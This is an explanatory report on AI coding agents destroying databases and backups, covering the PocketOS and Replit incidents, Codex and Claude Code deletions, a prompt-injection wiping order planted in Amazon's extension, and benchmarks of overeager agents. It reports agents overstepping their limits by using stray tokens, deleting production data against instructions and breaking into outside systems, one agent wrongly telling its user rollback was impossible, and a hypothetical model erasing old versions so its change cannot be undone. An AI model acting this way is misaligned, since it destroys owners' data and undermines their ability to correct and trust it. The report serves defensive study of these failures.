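# Accidental and Deliberate Erasure of Backups by AI Agents, and Which Backups Survive

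## What undo depends on, and how an agent can erase it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model writes a command or request, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing its next step. Companies let such agents edit code, run databases and manage cloud accounts, and the same access often extends to the backups, snapshots and version histories people need to undo a change. In April 2026 a coding agent mistakenly deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, along with its backups. The founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took a single call and nine seconds. In 2025 an intruder planted a deletion instruction in the coding extension of Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a syntax error kept the code from running. A company that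 loses its backups is in much the same position whether they were erased accidentally or deliberately, but the defences that would have saved them differ.

### What an agent holds

A coding agent usually has a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a file system, and access to a cloud provider's interface for creating, copying and deleting storage. The provider's software checks the credential sent with each request, such as a password, key or token, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the request. The credential identifies a principal, the account or identity under which the action runs, and the principal's permissions determine whether the action is allowed. An agent working under an administrator's account can therefore do anything the administrator can, even if its task requires much less.

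An agent's reach is everything it can change with the permissions it has and any others it can obtain by using them. An agent that can read files may find a token for another system in one of them, which puts that system within its reach too. The news site Botcrawl, relaying Crane's account, reports that the PocketOS agent found its token this way, in files unrelated to its task. A list of the tools a company has granted an agent can therefore understate what the agent can delete.

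Agents also read text that their owners did not write. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next, lists web pages, files, emails and tool output among the channels that an agent should not trust. Prompt injection is text planted in such a channel to make the agent follow an outsider's instruction. It works because a language model reads its user's request and a file's contents as one run of text, and may treat a sentence in the file as an order. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes the ordinary form, in which the agent opens a malicious file during a chat. In the case of the Amazon extension, the order was inside the product itself. *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability listing of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes code designed to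 call Amazon's command-line agent. In both forms the outsider needs no password for the victim's storage, because the deletion would run under the agent's principal and with the agent's reach.

### What undo needs

A recovery mechanism is anything that lets people return to an earlier state. Backups are copies kept for restoration, and snapshots are stored copies of a disk or database at one moment, usually managed from the same account as the original. Version histories, which record successive changes to files, and checkpoints, which save the state of work in progress, do the same on a smaller scale. The mechanism also includes the keys and accounts people need to use it.

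*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for how reversible an agent's actions are and sets three requirements for restoring a system exactly. The earlier state must exist in full, the principal must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet only the first requirement. The second is strict because Waghmare and Sufi are asking whether the actor that made the change could also reverse it. A company recovering from a disaster can relax it, as long as someone, preferably not the agent, has the authority to write the copy back. The scale also classes changes to access and credentials as hard to recover from, which suggests a fourth requirement, that the keys and accounts needed to reach the copy still work.

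Each requirement is a separate point at which recovery can fail.

Undo most obviously depends on having a copy, which an agent may delete, overwrite or leave incomplete. A restored database is of limited use if the documents its records refer to are gone. The copy's age also matters, because restoring an old snapshot discards whatever people did after it was taken, including work unrelated to the agent's mistake.

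If an agent closes the account that holds the backups, or removes the administrators' rights in it, the backups may remain intact on the provider's disks with nobody at the company able to restore them. The provider may be able to return the account after some days, but a business that cannot take bookings or payments in the meantime may suffer nearly as much damage as if the backups were permanently lost.

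Encryption keys are the least visible thing that undo depends on. Companies commonly encrypt their backups, and losing the key, which is often only 32 bytes long, can make an archive of any size unreadable. A check that counts the backups and confirms that they have not changed will not detect the missing key.

The last requirement is that the effects of the agent's action stay inside the system. A company can restore its customer table, but it cannot make a recipient forget an email or take back a record that the agent has published. Careless restoration can add to the harm. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent returned to an earlier state, with no record of what it has already sent, may send a payment again. They found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, a count they call a scoping estimate. The count covers research on agents' own stored state and does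 not measure how well companies keep backups, but it suggests that the builders of agents have thought far more about accumulating state than about reversing it.

### Whose aim, and what part the loss plays

The ways an agent can destroy a recovery mechanism can be classified by whose aim the deletion serves and what part the loss of undo plays in that aim. The deletion may serve nobody's aim, the user's task as the agent misread it, an outsider's aim, or the model's own. The loss of undo may be the goal, a means to something else, or a side effect.

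| Whose aim | Loss of undo is the goal | Loss of undo is a means | Loss of undo is a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | — | — | A command covers one folder more than the agent meant, and that folder holds the backups |
| The user's task, misread | — | — | The PocketOS agent deletes a database, and the backups go with it |
| An outsider's | — | An extortionist has an agent delete the backups, so that the victim must pay to get the data back | A planted order tells an agent to wipe everything, without singling out backups |
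| The model's own | — | A model deletes the earlier version of a system so that nobody can reverse a change it wants to keep | — |

The extortionist and the model in the table are hypothetical examples. The top row can have only one entry because a deletion that serves nobody's aim has neither a goal nor a means.

A practical test for the second question is what would happen if another copy turned up somewhere else. The extortionist's plan would fail, because the victim could restore the data and refuse to pay. Nothing would change for the PocketOS agent, which gained nothing from the backups being gone. A person or agent whose plan would fail if a copy survived has a reason to keep looking for copies.

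From here on, accidental erasure means the unintended loss of a recovery mechanism, including loss caused by an agent exceeding its task. Adversarial erasure means loss caused by an action that serves an aim hostile to the owner, whether that aim is an outsider's or the model's own. The order to wipe everything is therefore adversarial, even if the person who gave it never thought about backups, but its effects resemble those of a very large accident. A copy in an account the agent cannot reach would survive without special protection, and a copy the agent failed to notice might survive too. If the person also told the agent to find the backups, only the unreachable copy would still be safe.

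Some of the empty cells describe cases that could happen. Suppose a user asks an agent to erase one customer's data permanently, as privacy law may require, and the agent applies the request to every customer. The agent then takes permanent loss to be the goal of its task, and a thorough agent would search for copies, as a saboteur would. Nobody involved is hostile, so the erasure counts as accidental. This case is a problem for any defence that relies on accidents being haphazard.

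### Error, recklessness and intent

Dependability research, the study of how systems keep working when something in them goes wrong, makes a similar distinction. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) divides the faults that people cause into malicious ones, introduced to cause harm, and non-malicious ones. It divides the non-malicious faults into mistakes, which are unintended actions the operator is unaware of, and bad decisions, which are intended actions that turn out to be wrong. Bad decisions include breaking an operating procedure without realising what damage may follow.

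An agent makes a mistake when its command deletes a folder it didn't mean to include. If it deletes a storage volume, wrongly believing it holds only test data, it has made a bad decision, because it meant to delete that volume. Both are errors, and an agent that chose to run a deletion command may not have wanted to lose the data.

Recklessness, which means acting despite a known risk, fits this scheme less well. In the 2004 taxonomy, an operator who makes a bad decision does not realise at the time that it is a fault, whereas a reckless operator has seen some sign of danger and goes ahead. Anthropic uses the word somewhat differently in its 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. There it means a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, which would also cover a model that never considered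 the harm. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise because the names were similar, and deleted records. The model had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned that assumption. The deletion involved a mistake about what the task covered and, on Anthropic's reading, recklessness in attacking a real company without checking.

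There is also some evidence for the stricter sense. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals, and that analyses of its internal activity indicate it is aware of overstepping as it does so. These analyses are only indirect evidence of what the model knows, and it could know that it is breaking a rule without knowing that a backup will be lost.

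An erasure is intentional only if somebody wants the loss itself, for its own sake or for what it makes possible. Anthropic reviewed the four incidents and found no goals beyond the assigned task, which counts against placing them in the bottom row of the grid. This is the developer's own finding, and Anthropic has engaged METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents independently.

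In a prompt injection attack, one party can intend the harm while another makes the mistake. The outsider wants the backups deleted, and the agent may have mistaken the outsider's text for its user's request. Avižienis and colleagues classify a fault by the objective behind it, so under their scheme the deletion is malicious even if the agent meant no harm. They also count "humans and other systems" as possible intruders, which could include a model acting on a hostile aim of its own.

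### Why the difference matters more than blame

For someone designing backups, the important difference between accidental and deliberate erasure is which data gets deleted. If a company has twenty storage volumes and one holds the backups, an agent that mistakenly deletes a volume at random will delete the backups one time in twenty. An adversary who can reach all twenty and wants the backups gone will pick that volume every time. Real errors are rarely so evenly spread, but an agent that deletes a copy by mistake doesn't choose it because the owner depends on it.

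Security engineers have long distinguished accidental failures from deliberate attacks. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham argue that designers often get cryptographic protocols wrong, even though these may consist of only two to five messages, because a hostile opponent makes the system behave like a computer that gives wrong answers at the most inconvenient moment. They contrast this with "Murphy's" computer, on which things merely go wrong. Schneier adds, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, that such an opponent keeps trying and so may find a weakness too obscure to be exposed by chance.

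Anderson and Needham also give an example that applies to backups. The makers of a prepayment electricity meter protected the amount of money encoded on each customer's token but not the tariff. Fraudsters could then produce tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, which would keep a meter running almost forever. A company makes the same kind of mistake if it guards its stored copies closely but leaves their encryption key where an agent can delete it.

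Some defences work against both accidents and attacks. Surveys that Anderson and Needham cite, covering banking systems and utility meters, traced most real security failures to opportunists exploiting blunders in design and management. Avižienis and colleagues likewise hold that a fault from outside can do harm only where a vulnerability already exists. A backup that the agent's token can delete is such a vulnerability, and removing the token's permission to delete it protects against both a confused agent and a hijacked one. Measures that only make deletion unlikely, such as putting the backups in a folder the agent rarely visits or instructing it to leave them alone, reduce errors but don't stop an adversary, who can look in the folder and write an instruction that contradicts the company's.

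Reckless agents fall somewhere between the two. An agent bent on finishing its task may treat a refused request as an obstacle and search for another credential, as an intruder would. But unlike an intruder, once the task is done it has no reason to seek out copies that were not in its way.

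## How accidental deletions take the backups too

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It deleted the production database, the live one that the rental companies relied on. The fullest account is Crane's post on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

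The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one the system expected. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent had found a token that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains. Railway also accepted this token for deleting storage and carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

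The volume held the production database. According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the request deleted them too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. When he asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. A model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of why it acted, though this one fits the order of events.

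Press accounts differ on some of these points. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), PocketOS gave the agent the token to optimise infrastructure, and the agent misread a command to clean up unused resources. Crane's post doesn't mention such a command, and he and Railway both say the agent found the token on the user's machine.

### What came back

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy, so rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment company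 Stripe kept billing them.

The data was restored on Sunday. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, written for ABC News, Leib (2026) quotes Crane as saying Cooper got it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper gave the same figure, but counted from when his team connected with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says the recovery appears complete, and Railway also says the customer has all its data back.

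Railway's own account is a company blog post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers schedule one set of backups themselves, and Railway keeps a second set, which it calls disaster backups, at another site in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. Abdelwahab writes that the agent's request made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests that at least some of the data still existed. A later reply on Railway's support forum attributed the rescue to a snapshot but did not make clear which set it belonged to. Either way, PocketOS recovered its data from a copy that the agent's request had not destroyed and that Crane could not see or restore himself.

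### Copies that share the fate of the original

A backup kept in the same volume as the database helps if someone damages the data inside the database, but not if the volume itself is lost. Keeping more backups in that volume doesn't solve this. Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies kept for 27 and monthly copies kept for 89. A customer who switched on all three schedules would have about a dozen copies reaching back almost three months, but if they were all in one volume, a single request could delete them all. Crane quotes another line from Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups."

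Abdelwahab describes the loss somewhat differently, as a cascading delete, in which software that deletes one item also deletes everything recorded as belonging to it. A provider could lose backups this way even if they were on separate disks, as long as its records listed them as part of the volume. Although either kind of loss would look the same on the customer's dashboard, the chances of recovery differ. Backups physically in the volume should have gone when its contents did, but if the cascade removed only the records that pointed to them, Railway's engineers could still find the data.

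A later case on Railway's support forum suggests that Crane goes too far in arguing that a copy in the same volume protects against no failure that matters. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), the owner of a children's science education business asked for help after a command inside the database removed all its tables, including bookings, customers and financial records. The owner did not say whether an agent ran it. The owner had read about PocketOS and asked for the same rescue, but Railway's support refused. They explained that the volume was intact and that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of volumes, not commands that a customer runs inside a database. Only backups that the customer had set up could have restored the tables, and there were none.

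Ordinary volume backups would therefore have saved this business, although they were useless to PocketOS. The safeguard that saved PocketOS did not help in this case. The owner was trying to rebuild the data from a copy of the database's files and its log of changes when they closed the thread. They complained that Railway's blog post had arguably implied that customers had more protection than they did.

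Restoring a backup can also destroy other backups. In a later guide to its database service, Railway warns that restoring a backup removes any newer ones. Someone who restores last week's backup when yesterday's would have been enough loses yesterday's, although Railway keeps the volume that was in use before the restoration. An agent could make this mistake while trying to repair an earlier one. The guide also says that customers can restore a backup only into the project and environment it came from, so the backup still depends on the system it is meant to protect.

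### A token wider than its purpose

Crane says that Railway gave no warning that a token made for web domains could also delete storage, and that PocketOS would never have stored it had he known. He considers every Railway token equivalent to full administrator access, which Abdelwahab disputes. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and customers could limit a project token to a single environment. It also offered a separate kind of access for outside applications, with permissions that the user grants one by one. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

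A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. As Abdelwahab describes them, the first three kinds of token differ in where they work but not in what they may do there. Managing a live service's domains presumably requires access to the production project, and a token limited to that project could perhaps still have deleted the production volume. A token limited to staging could not, but it would have been useless for the job PocketOS had in mind. After the incident, Crane demanded limits by operation as well as by environment and resource, which would have let the token change domains and nothing else.

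### Test and production confused

PocketOS lost its database because the agent mistook production storage for test storage. The same mistake caused several other losses, but recovery results varied widely.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the agent of Replit, which hosts both the coding tool and the finished program. By his account on X, the agent deleted the production database although he had told it to make no more changes, then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. An owner who believed the agent might have started rebuilding by hand, and perhaps overwritten something the rollback needed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and said that the company had backups. Replit then began separating development databases from production ones automatically.

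A year later, a developer let Claude Opus 5 work directly on the live database of a personal website, with permission to run commands and fix problems in the database's structure. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, retells the developer's Reddit post. The agent used a tool that compares the database's current structure with its recorded history of changes. The tool first empties a scratch database, then rebuilds the structure there from that history. The agent gave the tool the address of the live database instead of a scratch one.

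The reset erased the data in all 22 tables, including nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with users, reviews and ratings. The tool then rebuilt the database structure from an outdated history. That history didn't include the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two tables were lost entirely. The developer recovered most of the information from backups and from data that survived elsewhere, but had to rebuild part of the site and refill the database. The developer is the only source for this account.

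Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, reported a similar loss that month with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, his screenshot shows the model saying it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which emptied the tables of a live database. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and they often clear the database first so that every run starts from the same state.

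In both cases the software did what it was designed to do to a disposable database. Developers have no reason to make such a tool keep a copy of what it wipes, and a general warning of data loss may not stop an agent that is treating the data as worthless. The warning would have to identify the database as the live one.

### Cleanup on the wrong path

An agent can also delete the wrong files when clearing away its own temporary files. Shortly after OpenAI launched the GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026, the technology investor Matt Shumer reported that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. He had been using full-access mode, which lets the agent run commands directly on the computer. According to eWeek, his screenshot shows a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash.

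OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of reports of accidental deletions by Codex, its coding agent. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained how they most commonly happened (quoted in Willison, 2026). The user had given Codex full access without automatic review of its actions or a sandbox, which limits the files a command can touch. The model then tried to point the system variable for the user's home directory to a temporary folder, and mistakenly deleted the real home directory. A home directory usually contains a person's documents and projects, often with the projects' local version histories and the keys to other systems, so deleting it can remove both the work and several ways of recovering it.

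OpenAI called this an "honest mistake". The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the company also said it should not happen even in unprotected mode. OpenAI began updating its documentation, steering users towards safer permission modes and adding safeguards, and it promised a fuller analysis. Sottiaux's explanation does not cover Lemos's database, which the model emptied by running tests. The Decoder points to a broader tendency that OpenAI had already documented, in which the model looks for another way round an obstacle and takes destructive action instead of asking. A third user, Kudish, recovered his data from backups, according to eWeek.

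In September 2026, a developer on Windows asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a mirror, a second copy of his project. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), whose title quotes the agent's words "I broke something", relays the developer's analysis. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote one to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 directory junctions, which look like ordinary folders but link to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and emptied it.

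The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 belonged to the project itself. The script also deleted files in the folder where Git, a version-control program, keeps the project's local history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. The agent reported the damage only after the script finished. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

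Because the links connected the copy to the original, a deletion meant for one reached the other. The agent had also planned to delete the old copy before making its replacement. Even without the links, the project would have had no mirror for a time, and any other mistake during that time would have affected the only version left.

### A backup that had already failed

In October 2026 the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a television competition, lost its finished edit weeks before broadcast. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, whose unnamed sources say an AI agent with access to the production server deleted the edit. The programme director blamed a failed backup system. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to re-edit the whole season.

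The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI, so the agent's part in the loss remains in dispute. If the director is right about the backups, the deletion did not need to reach them. The production still had its raw footage but could not use it to recover months of editing decisions, much as PocketOS could rebuild some bookings from payment records without recovering its database.

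### Who was responsible

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, but thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they affected all its customers. Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had written safety rules into its project, but the agent broke the rules and no guardrail stopped it. Crane also cited a December 2025 case in which, he says, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode that is supposed to keep the agent read-only until the user approves its plan. He concluded that written instructions to a model are only advisory, so the systems that receive its requests must enforce the limits. He left Anthropic's share of responsibility for a later post.

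Cooper first replied to Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". He later told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" held a token with full permissions and called an old part of Railway's interface. In that description, the agent and the token belonged to PocketOS and the outdated interface to Railway. A Railway reply in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms that deletions made through the dashboard already had a 48-hour delay. The request the agent used took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to such requests and to the deletion of backups. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it reported the recovery.

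Many people blamed the customer. Baba Aissa (2026), in the French report *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), describes readers criticizing Crane after he accused the agent. In the forum thread on Railway's backups, one participant told others they would be fine as long as they did not leave a production key in a random file. The developer who lost his project in September got a similar response. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, sums it up as FAFO, slang that roughly means "you asked for it".

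The criticism has some merit, since PocketOS had stored a powerful token in a readable file and had no recent copy outside Railway. Crane replies that Railway never told him how much the token could do and buried the warning about backups in its documentation. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News. Lemos had initially sided with the critics. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, a Romanian report relaying The Register, he defended the model in an internal discussion and blamed the first reported loss on the user's overly broad permissions, until he lost his own database too.

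These positions are largely compatible, because each party controlled a different step. Anthropic trained the model that chose to delete a volume, and Cursor could have held the request until a person approved it. Once the agent had sent the request, only a delayed deletion or a separate copy at Railway, or a current copy that PocketOS kept somewhere else, could still help PocketOS.

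## How often agents delete what nobody asked them to delete

The incidents show what agents can destroy but not how often they do it, because people post about lost databases and nobody counts the sessions that ended without harm. To estimate a rate, researchers give agents a fixed set of ordinary tasks and count the runs in which an agent does something the user had not authorised. In the two main academic benchmarks, the same coding agent, running different models, had both the lowest rate (0.2%) and the highest (57.2%). Much of that gap probably comes from how the benchmarks score runs.

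### OverEager-Gen

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if the user's request did not authorise it, even by implication, and it changes something or reads a file marked as sensitive. The request must be harmless, and the agent must be able to complete it without overstepping. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old settings file with the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

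The OverEager-Gen benchmark builds its scenarios by varying 101 seed scenarios, for example by rewording the request or adding irrelevant files. Each scenario contains traps, which are rules that detect particular forbidden actions, such as deleting the credentials file. Before admitting a scenario, the software checks that its format is valid, that an agent could set off every trap, and that an agent could also finish the task without setting off any. It then compares a cautious, a moderate and an overeager script. Each bolder script must set off every trap that the more cautious one does, and the overeager script must set off at least one that the cautious script avoids. Of 505 candidates, 500 passed. The other five were duplicates, so the script comparison did not exclude any scenario.

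Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 tests on four agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. They tested 15 pairings of these agents with six models. They switched off the prompts that ask a user to confirm an action, so the results describe agents working unsupervised. Under the fixed scoring rules, a run counted as overeager if the agent triggered even one trap.

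OpenHands had rates between 0.2% and 4.5%, depending on the model. Most other pairings fell between 5.4% and 16.9%, but Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 reached 27.7%. That last figure should be treated with caution because the paper's numbers for this pairing are inconsistent. The paper reports 500 runs with 14 critical violations, and 91.2% of runs with none. If the other 8.8% each had at least one, 14 violations could cover at most about 160 runs in total.

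These rates also cover much more than deletion, including reading passwords and weakening security checks. Qu and colleagues give a breakdown for a repeat of the benchmark with newly generated scenarios, and three of its categories concern destruction:

| Category | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up too much | 8.0% | 9.3% | 36.0% | 20.0% |
| Destroying data | 0.0% | 2.7% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
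| Exceeding the task in Git | 3.3% | 6.7% | 14.0% | 1.7% |
| All 24 categories | 12.4% | 8.5% | 12.9% | 2.3% |

OpenHands had by far the lowest overall rate, but it overstepped in a fifth of the cleanup runs. The bottom row is therefore little help in choosing an agent to clear out old files. Each category has only 25 or 30 scenarios, so a few runs can change a percentage substantially.

Two people independently labelled a sample of 50 runs to check the scoring. They confirmed 19 of the 25 runs that the rules had flagged and found none that the rules had missed. The six false alarms came from scenarios about race conditions, in which two processes use the same file at once. The overall rates are therefore probably somewhat too high, but the sample contained no false alarms in the deletion categories.

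A separate experiment tested whether agents behave better when the request states what they may touch. In 76 pairs of scenarios that differed only in that statement, removing it raised Claude Code's rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with the model Sonnet 4.6, and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. In the full benchmark, where the scenarios also differed in other ways, the difference with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Stating the scope clearly may help, but the larger estimate comes from a small set of scenarios whose results varied considerably when the researchers repeated the test.

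### SNARE and a reversed ranking

Much the same team built a second benchmark, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), because giving every agent the same fixed scenarios can miss weaknesses that other scenarios would expose. It contains scenarios for 24 kinds of overreach. In one scenario, an agent cleaning up files must decide whether a folder called "legacy" is disposable. In another, it must pick the right database when one name ends in "test" and the other in "prod". The tasks take at least eight steps on the intended path, more than in many simple tests, and each offers a shortcut that oversteps the user's permission.

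The team used 1,000 checked scenarios to test four agents, each paired with five models. Each of the 20 pairings had 500 runs, for 10,000 in total. Every kind of overreach was tested at least 15 times per pairing, and the software used the remaining runs to test the kinds that pairing had already shown most often. It also added pressure to each scenario, such as a claim of urgency, a supposed order from a senior manager or bait files. Agents overstepped in 19.51% of runs, with rates ranging from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5.

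Qu and colleagues call these elicitation rates, meaning they measure how often the method can provoke overreach, not how often it occurs in normal work. Some of the added pressure also makes it less clear what the user has authorised. One possible addition tells the agent to feel free to clean up anything else, which it could reasonably take as permission.

The two benchmarks rank the agents very differently, even with the same model:

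| Agent with Sonnet 4.6 | OverEager-Gen | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

The OverEager-Gen paper attributes OpenHands' low rate to the agent asking before it continues. But the researchers had switched off confirmations for OpenHands too, and it came last in SNARE. A change in scoring could also explain the different results. SNARE keeps the traps but also counts a run as overeager if the agent leaves behind or removes a file without being asked. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this can count changes a user would have accepted. An agent that leaves its working notes in the folder could fail without deleting anything.

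This second rule appears to account for most of SNARE's headline rate. Across 16 of the pairings, the average violation rate for the traps alone was between 1.6% and 6.5% at each stage of testing. It did not rise as testing went on, so steering the runs towards known weaknesses probably contributed less than the second rule.

The scoring also makes individual scenarios hard to interpret. In the OverEager-Gen repeat, no agent failed any of the 24 scenarios about similar names, although confusion between test and production has caused several real losses. In SNARE, all 19 pairings that attempted a scenario about similarly named parts of a computing cluster failed it. This could mean that the scenario exposes a common weakness, or that completing the task almost inevitably breaks the rule on files.

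Both papers nevertheless find that the agent software matters as well as the model. In SNARE, the software accounted for 56% of the explained variation between pairings of software and model, the model for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest. A model's score in one coding tool is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another, although the sizes of these effects depend on the scoring.

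### What developers measure

The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the model was working. A model might erase those edits while trying to restore the files it expected. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. OpenAI also used a new evaluation to measure how well the model preserved such edits and avoided destructive actions.

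OpenAI used the same training for the next version, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains. For the one after that, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) adds another measure, instructions in the command-line tool to clear up conflicting edits with the user before proceeding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives the scores, on which higher is better:

| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
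|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Reverts its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Preserves the user's work while reverting | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomes the rise to 88% but points out that the model still fails to avoid 12% of destructive actions. That 12% applies to cases chosen to test this weakness, not to everyday sessions. The training also covered much the same situation as the evaluation, so a good score may not carry over to other situations, such as an agent choosing which storage volume to delete.

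The lower two rows come from a harder test, in which the agent must undo its own changes after a long period of work without damaging the user's work. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on this test than its predecessor, even though it had the best score for avoiding destructive actions. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained for this task, did much better but scored only 0.53 for preserving the user's work. An owner who asks an agent to undo its own mistake could therefore lose more work.

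*GPT-5.6*, thezvi's review of that model's system card, reports that performance on avoiding accidental destruction declined. In separate tests of coding work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, including by taking or attempting actions nobody had requested, though it describes the absolute rates as low. OpenAI published this finding before users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files.

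OpenAI grades such behaviour by severity. The security company NeuralTrust reports that Sol took more severity-3 actions than GPT-5.5 in a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work. It quotes OpenAI as describing severity 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate". That wording is about what the user would expect, so a count of severity-3 actions is not a count of deletions.

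One example in OpenAI's card did involve deletion. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their processes and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved changes might be gone. The version history could not have restored those changes because nobody had committed them to it.

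The rate of destructive actions by Anthropic's models fell from 8.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.8% with Claude Mythos Preview, according to a secondhand source. Even if accurate, the 0.8% figure doesn't show that Claude Mythos Preview is 17 times safer than GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had a 14% failure rate at avoiding destructive actions. A test full of conflicting edits will produce a higher rate than one in which most tasks offer little to destroy. To compare the models fairly, the developers would need to run each other's models on the same tasks, in the same agent software and with the same permissions, and count the same actions.

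### From a rate to a number of losses

A company that wants to know how many deletions to expect needs more than a benchmark rate, because most real sessions don't contain a trap. The expected number of unrequested deletions is

*N* × *q* × *p*,

where *N* is the number of sessions, *q* is the share of sessions in which the agent has an opportunity to delete something it shouldn't, and *p* is the chance that it does so when it has the opportunity.

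Suppose a company runs 12,000 sessions a year and one in 100 presents such an opportunity. If *p* is 2.7%, the rate at which Codex CLI overstepped in OverEager-Gen's data-destruction scenarios, the company should expect about 3.2 unrequested deletions a year. If sessions are independent, the chance of at least one is about 96%. If only one session in 1,000 presents an opportunity, the expected number falls to 0.32 and the chance of at least one to about 28%.

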